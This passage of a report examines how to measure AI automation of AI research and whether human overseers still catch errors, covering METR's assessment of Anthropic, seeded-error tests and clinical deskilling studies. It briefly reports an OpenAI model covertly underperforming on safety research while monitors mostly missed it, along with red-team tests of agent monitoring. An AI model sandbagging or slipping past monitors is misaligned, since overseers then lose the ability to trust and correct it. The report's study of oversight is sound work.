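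## Measurements inside AI companies

Errors that reviewers miss matter more when the work under review is building the next AI system. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if engineers spend as long on review as they used to, each line gets an eighth of the time it once did.

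A flaw that goes undetected may end up in the tools that train the next model, which will then write even more of the code. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were among the backers of a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced the statement in a newsletter.

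### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between the oversight that AI research and development (R&D) needs and the oversight it gets. People oversee the process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. Their capacity for oversight is separate and includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools, some of which a company may leave unused to save money. Of these quantities, capacity is the closest to human control, because people can have control without using it.

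AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can read, or results they cannot understand. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. But AI agents leave fuller records than people do, and they can check one another's work continuously.

The same output can come with very different numbers of missed defects, depending on how the work is checked. To use invented numbers, suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, five of them have defects, and reviewers catch four. AI then raises output to 800 changes a week and halves the defect rate, so there are 20 defects. If the reviewers can read only 200 of the changes as carefully as before, they catch four defects and 16 get through. If an AI reviewer also reads the other 600 and catches 90% of the defects there, only two or three get through, provided it doesn't overlook the same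 kinds of mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. The table shows which of them bear on the extent to which AI has automated research, the pace of AI progress, and oversight. For the oversight metrics, the last column also shows whether each concerns how much oversight the work needs, how much people can provide, or how much they achieve.

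| Metric | Automation | Speed of progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Yes | Yes | |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Yes | Yes | Need |
| Yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Yes | Yes | |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Yes | Yes | Capacity |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Yes | Yes | Capacity, achieved |
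| How the company divides its computing between activities | Yes | | |
| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Yes | | |
| List of actions AI may take, and the approval each requires | Yes | | Need |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Need, achieved |
| How researchers spend their time | Yes | | Achieved |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | | | Need, achieved |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | | | Need |
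| Tests for behaviour that developers did not intend | | | Need |
| Tests of whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage work | | | Capacity |

Chan and colleagues classify AI performance on research tasks as a leading indicator, because AI has to be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. They say many of the other metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. When those metrics start to look worrying, there may be little time left to respond.

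Nobody knows how much test scores overstate AI's ability to do research. Most tests cover software engineering, with clear instructions and a checkable result, whereas a researcher may spend weeks deciding what to try. Spending and staffing figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else, computing makes up 60% of the total. A 25% rise in chip prices would raise that share to 65%, even if AI were doing no more of the work. The number of researchers may even rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while some essential task still depends on them.

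That last task is a problem for all the automation metrics. AI might do 95% of the work while the pace of progress still depends on people choosing the research direction. If AI took over that choice too, progress could speed up dramatically, but the metrics would barely change. The credit committee's measure had the same problem when the share of all-human coalitions fell from 0.8% to zero.

Defects in AI's work are the most direct measure of the oversight gap, but people may take months to find them. The latest month will nearly always look better than it was, because people have had the least time to find its defects. A company could correct for this by counting only the defects found within a fixed period after the work was done, such as ninety days, but it would still have to wait that long for each figure.

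### Looking for a break at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to detect a structural break while it may still be under way. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

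The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Indexes of this kind usually assume that

share of tasks solved = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply results depend on the difference between them. With a = 1, a model that improves from 50% to 73% on a benchmark has gained one unit of capability. A model that already solves 95% gains the same unit by reaching 98%, so near the top a few lucky answers can look like a lot of progress. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks.

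According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any change. If anyone chose October 2025 because the graph bends there, the interval is also too narrow for the same reason that a Chow test fails when the analyst picks the date from the data.

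Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case the pooled figure could be the misleading one.

The baseline may not have been steady either. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first came out in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's progress followed that pattern, the baseline rate is an average of a slower stretch and a faster one, and a comparison with the faster stretch alone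 would give a ratio below 1.9.

### A jump or a new trend?

A single unusually good model can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds another 10. The index rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but by 15 again the next year.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, might have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that view, but argues that the internal models on METR's graph rule it out. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and reached an intermediate position, finding that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep.

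Outsiders would have had trouble telling a jump from a lasting change, because the most useful points on the graph came from models they could not see. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate grew as Anthropic released more data, from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation in September to about 1.7 in another's and 1.9 in METR's assessment. Kahn and Rich's estimates for American productivity reversed several times over six years, so a few weeks of steady movement is only mildly reassuring.

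Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement partly on unpublished evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

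METR received no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had been offered and declined a job there. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. The people who saw the hidden evidence reached about the same figure as the public index, so the evidence evidently did not overturn that figure. Readers have to rely on METR's account of how strongly the evidence supports it.

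### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. They thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. Much of their reasoning is redacted.

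Interviewees gave different explanations. Brinsa reports that one researcher said they were trying many more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and developers' estimates of their own speed are unreliable.

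*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how researchers could work twelve times as fast while AI progress is only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies use more computing and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half the growth and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

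Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of research = √(labour × computing for experiments).

Tripling the speed with no extra computing requires nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for a smaller improvement in methods, Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much is needed, rising to perhaps ten once the easier ideas have run out. This matches the staff's own estimate, but the match is weak evidence because Cotra says that substantially higher or lower figures are also plausible.

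Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from the eightfold rise in code instead. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the calculation overstates AI's effect.

An experiment would be more convincing than any of these calculations. Anthropic could withhold its best internal model from randomly chosen teams for a month and compare how many experiments they and the other teams completed. The company would lose some research time, but it would learn whether its researchers could still do the work without the model, which matters more for human control than the exact speed-up.

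### The dispute over a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs.

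Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updates*, the review came out on 8 May, about three months after the report.

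In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. But according to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

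In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November together with the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That week, Cotra reported that Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy and METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

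Part of the disagreement is about what "twice as fast" is compared with. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the present with the past, while the August statement compared research with AI to research without it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be making it only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Someone could therefore accept METR's central figures and still defend the August statement.

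The policy uses yet another baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed more slowly than usual just before October 2025, as METR thinks possible, its figure compares the present with too low a baseline. But any help AI was already giving researchers in 2024 and 2025 raised the baseline, which would make the ratio too low. Cotra may well be right that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the 1.9 figure alone is not enough to establish that. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by publishing its central estimate, range and baseline in August.

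### What happened during the thirteen months

If the break came in October 2025, the public learned of it thirteen months later. That is faster than the five years economists needed to recognise changes in productivity growth, but AI changed a great deal during those thirteen months.

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about twelvefold in the thirteen months between the break and METR's publication. If the best models could handle one-hour tasks at the time of the break, they could handle tasks of about twelve hours by publication.

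The exact multiple is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the increase would be about tenfold or sixteenfold, respectively. The horizons themselves were much less robust, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3.

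METR finished its work on 29 October and published it a week later, so publication accounted for little of the thirteen-month delay. Most of the delay came before METR started, while Anthropic was building the models that would later make a new trend visible. Anthropic had an estimate close to two by August, nearly three months before the public did. At METR's rate, time horizons grew by about 70% in those three months.

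Outsiders could have turned to faster but less reliable measures, such as revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased. If Anthropic starts with 10% of the two companies' combined revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Someone looking only at the total could easily mistake this composition effect for a structural break in AI progress.

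### The missing figures on oversight

Faster progress leaves less time to notice a loss of control and makes it more important to know whether review is keeping up. It is not itself a loss of control, and METR's estimate of 1.9 would be the same whether Anthropic's researchers understood every important change to their models or had stopped reading the changes.

AI companies do not routinely publish figures that would show this, such as how many hours their researchers spend reviewing AI's work, what share of that work gets past review with serious defects, or how often managers adopt an AI recommendation on a major training run without changing it. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's August risk report revealed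 some of the company's mistakes, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosing more than it had to. A list of mistakes is useful, but it can't show a trend unless readers also know how much work the company checked to find them.

Tests of companies' monitoring systems come closest to measuring capacity for oversight. METR lists two from 2026. In one, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but they were single tests at different companies, so they do not show whether monitoring is getting better or worse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

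Companies have a weaker case for keeping oversight figures secret than for keeping training methods secret. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on the grounds that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. The number of hours people spend on review would help rivals far less. Chan and colleagues give a low to moderate sensitivity rating to both data on researchers' time and the share of planted sabotage that monitors catch. They consider defect rates and AI's role in major decisions more sensitive. They suggest that companies could report some of the sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

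Industry averages could conceal a decline at one company. If ten companies of equal size each catch 90% of planted sabotage and one of them falls to 50%, the average drops only to 86%. A government would therefore need figures from each company and someone independent to check them, since a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated.

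## Experiments and clinical studies on whether overseers still catch errors

Even if companies published their oversight figures, a low override rate could mean either that the AI had improved or that people had stopped checking. The high approval rate Anthropic reported for its coding agent is ambiguous in the same way.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Suppose a bank's AI system makes 1,000 loan recommendations a month, of which 125 are wrong. Loan officers catch 80% of the wrong ones and never reject a right one, so they override 100 recommendations, or 10% of the total. A year later the override rate is 4%. The table gives two possible explanations.

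| | A year ago | Now, if the AI improved | Now, if officers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 125 | 50 | 125 |
| Share that officers catch | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Overrides | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 25 | 10 | 85 |

In a seeded-error test, the bank slips known errors into the officers' work and counts how many they catch. Out of 50 seeded errors, the officers would catch about 40 if the AI had improved, but only about 16 if they were checking less. The bank can then estimate how many mistakes the AI makes by dividing the number of real overrides by the catch rate. With 40 real overrides, the estimate is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 mistakes in the first case and 40 ÷ 0.32 = 125 in the second.

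Smaller declines take longer to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the bank would need about 290 seeded errors from before the fall and 290 from after it. At 30 a month, each set would take nearly ten months to collect.

The arithmetic assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the AI stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be subtler, and officers may catch fewer of them even if they are just as careful as before. The bank would need to seed both old and new kinds of error. If officers caught fewer of the old kinds than before, that would suggest they had got worse.

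### What airports have learned

For at least twenty years, airports have tested their baggage screeners with software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to scans of passengers' bags. The images appear in 1% to 4% of scans. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

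Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored well on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the projected images, so the scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

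Comparing individual screeners even roughly took about 100 tests each at first and 189 by the end, when most were scoring close to the maximum. A loan officer who reviews 200 recommendations a month, 3% of them planted as tests, would need about 17 months to complete 100 tests. The bank could pool its officers' results to get an overall figure much sooner.

The screeners' average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the test images. At a bank, growing familiarity with the tests could hide a real loss of skill.

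Some test images also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report that about one image in six has a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In their experiment with 83 screeners, poorly aligned threats were easier to detect, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without this flaw the miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Office workers might find it much easier to spot a test if, say, every seeded loan application had the same invented employer.

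Testing also changes how carefully people look. Screeners are more likely to miss threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of the projected images is to make threats appear more often. Staff who know that errors are being planted may therefore catch more real errors than staff elsewhere. That helps the bank, but it makes the bank's catch rate a poor guide to offices that don't run tests.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using planted errors to find out whether people are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. One reply points out that such tests concentrate on errors the testers expect. It adds that an institution may respond slowly to a problem its staff have correctly identified, or not respond at all for fear of liability. A bank's loan officer, for example, could catch every planted error and still have no authority to stop a loan. The bank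 could also record what happened after each real error an officer reported, and how long the response took.

### People reviewing AI's work

A low catch rate is evidence of a decline only if there is a baseline to compare it with. People missed many errors before they had AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which researchers planted major errors in papers and sent them to reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

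Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers who used an AI agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result (39%). When they missed a defect and gave a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

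In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but in only 35 did their tests produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. A company that counted checks would therefore have concluded that oversight was nearly universal. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

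Keyboard activity would have been a worse measure. Programmers who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed one. Those who fixed a defect also took nearly twice as long on the task.

After the first three tasks, the programmers saw their results. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the increase. Seeing the agent fail may have had a shorter-lived effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct work came in between. The second group included only six people, so this is weak evidence that one success is enough to restore misplaced trust.

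The experiment had no group working without AI and lasted one session, so it cannot show that using AI had made these programmers worse at checking. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

Other studies have found much less deference to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was no higher than 9% in either group. Committing to an answer first may have made participants less likely to defer, whereas many workplaces show people the AI's answer from the start.

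*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue samples. Readers were more accurate overall with the AI, and they adopted a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of assisted readings. That percentage is low partly because it is a share of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 2% of assisted readings, for example, readers would have adopted one in ten of its errors.

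The conditions of the work probably explain some of the differences between these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An override rate could therefore fall because a software update added two clicks to rejecting a recommendation. Training in how AI works does not reliably protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, cites a trial in which erroneous AI advice still misled doctors who had had such training.

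### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

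Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies from before and after the AI was introduced, done by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If about half the colonoscopies came from each period, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it "points to a genuine change in behavior".

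The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived, such as the mix of patients examined without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 17% of low-risk patients. If doctors prefer to use AI for high-risk patients, and the share of these patients in unassisted examinations falls from half to a quarter, the detection rate in those examinations falls from 28.5% to about 23% with no loss of skill. A shift that large should be visible in patients' records, but a smaller one could account for part of the observed fall. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", which is worth investigating but does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

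A later study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
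|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14.

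The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also did no measurably better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study ignored polyps under 5 mm, which doctors are presumably more likely to miss when they look less carefully. If lost skill returns within weeks, the loss matters far less for human control than a permanent one would, provided somebody notices it while people can still switch the AI off.

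### How AI can hide a loss of skill

While the AI is running, it makes up for what people miss. Suppose a doctor notices 80% of polyps, the AI marks 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 98%. If the doctor's own rate then falls to 60%, they still find 96% together. A clinic that tracked only assisted examinations would see a decline of two percentage points, which it might easily attribute to chance. But if the AI failed, the doctor would miss twice as many polyps as before the decline. In the MIT economists' model of shared knowledge, decisions can stay good for years in the same way.

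Having doctors regularly work without AI would reveal the difference. The clinic would have to choose the unassisted examinations at random, because doctors might otherwise switch the AI off only for easy cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, it would need about 820 unassisted examinations from before the AI arrived and 820 from after the fall. A group of clinics that did 800 colonoscopies a month, one in ten of them without AI, would take just over ten months to collect the second set.

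Clinics that did this would be withholding the AI's help from a tenth of their patients, which matters because in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. They could instead use recordings of old examinations, which would put nobody at risk but would not show whether a doctor still steers the camera carefully.

### Can people judge for themselves?

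Asking people whether they still check the AI's work and could manage without it would be much cheaper, but a trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to doubt their answers. The trial recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Dubach (2026) puts the gap between the believed and measured effects at 39 percentage points.

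The slowdown finding is out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks from the study for that reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

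Holding back tasks can bias the result substantially. Suppose AI cuts the time by 40% on half of all tasks and saves no time on the rest, so the average saving is 20%, counting every task equally. If developers hold back half the tasks AI speeds up, the average saving on the tasks they submit is only about 13%.

The same reluctance would interfere with periodic sessions of work without AI, since the people who depend on AI most might be the least willing to take part. The number who refuse could itself be an indicator, but it would be ambiguous, since people may refuse because they have lost the skill or because AI is so useful that working without it wastes their time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals in its study.

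Programmers can misjudge their speed and still notice errors, but those in *Looks Fine to Me* also judged poorly whether their finished code was correct. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. The 16 who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.9 points higher, out of five, for the one they caught. Comparing different people's ratings was uninformative. An employer who wanted to use self-reports would do better to ask the same people repeatedly about specific pieces of work than to survey the staff once a year about how careful they are.

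### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that companies design agents in ways that make this worse. An agent produces plans, logs and results faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for approval, so people start approving by habit. They also get less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because people are left to handle the rare, difficult cases while losing the experience they need to handle them.

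Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of it, whether or not any company intends this, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

There is good evidence that people often check agents' work badly. The evidence that using AI makes them worse at it is mixed, and the colonoscopy studies concern a tool that marks polyps on a screen, which requires much less of its users than an agent does. The feedback loop is plausible but largely untested. Sharma and colleagues found that the scoring model they tested did not give higher scores to disempowering answers, but they looked at single replies rather than agents trained on the approvals of tired reviewers.

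Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The programmers who fixed nearly twice as many hidden defects after seeing their results give the objection some support. But most people who work with agents never get such feedback, because nobody has planted errors in their work or told them what they missed.

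Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including planted errors, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. An employer could use these to test whether the design of agents makes reviewers catch fewer errors. It could randomly assign reviewers to an agent with the usual approval prompts, an agent that asks for their view first, or no agent, then give all three groups the same planted errors each month for a year. If catch rates fell only with the usual prompts, that would support the argument about design. If they fell with both agents but not without one, the problem would be working with agents at all.

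Such a test is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might use the scores in performance reviews. Staff would then have a strong reason to learn what the seeded errors look like.

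## Statistics on the economy, culture and the state

Seeded errors can reveal whether people in one office still check an AI's work, if their managers agree to the test. National statistics cover everyone and are public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper that introduced the hypothesis, proposes indicators for the economy, culture and politics, including labour's share of national income, how much money AI spends unsupervised, the proportion of widely consumed content that AI makes, and AI's part in legal processes and policy. The paper's argument about taxation suggests another indicator, the share of state revenue that depends on human work.

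Labour's share has a long official record, which makes it the easiest to examine closely.

### How labour's share works

Labour's share is the part of income that workers receive as pay and benefits, as opposed to what owners receive as profit, rent and interest. It bears on human influence through workers' bargaining power and what they can spend as customers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the share in American businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The calculation is

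labour's share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ (price of output × quantity of output).

Labour's share of output equals the labour cost of each unit of output divided by its price, so the share falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labour costs, as they did in the second quarter of 2026. Output here means value added, or what businesses sell minus what they buy from one another. The table uses indexes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September for all businesses, including farms.

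| 2017 = 100 | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit of output | 123.7 | 124.0 | +0.2% |
| Price of output | 130.2 | 132.5 | +1.8% |
| Labour's share, relative to 2017 | 95.0 | 93.6 | −1.5% |

Hourly pay rose faster than output per hour, so labour became slightly more expensive per unit produced. Labour's share of income still fell by nearly a percentage point because prices jumped. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer. When an oil producer sells the same number of barrels at a higher price with the same staff, its profit rises and labour's share falls, even though no workers have been replaced.

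In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, yet labour's share of income was only 0.1 percentage points below the second-quarter figure published in September. Anyone using this share to gauge automation would have been far more worried by the second quarter than by the third.

The pay of self-employed people is also hard to measure, because their income mixes pay and profit. The bureau assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose AI halves what publishers pay freelance illustrators, who go on working the same hours, and the publishers keep the savings as profit. Income has moved from workers to owners, but workers' official share stays the same. Freelancers could easily be among the first to lose bargaining power to AI, since nobody has to dismiss them. The assumption can also make the share appear to fall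 when it hasn't. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in the published American share to the way statisticians estimated the pay of the self-employed.

### How far the figures move after publication

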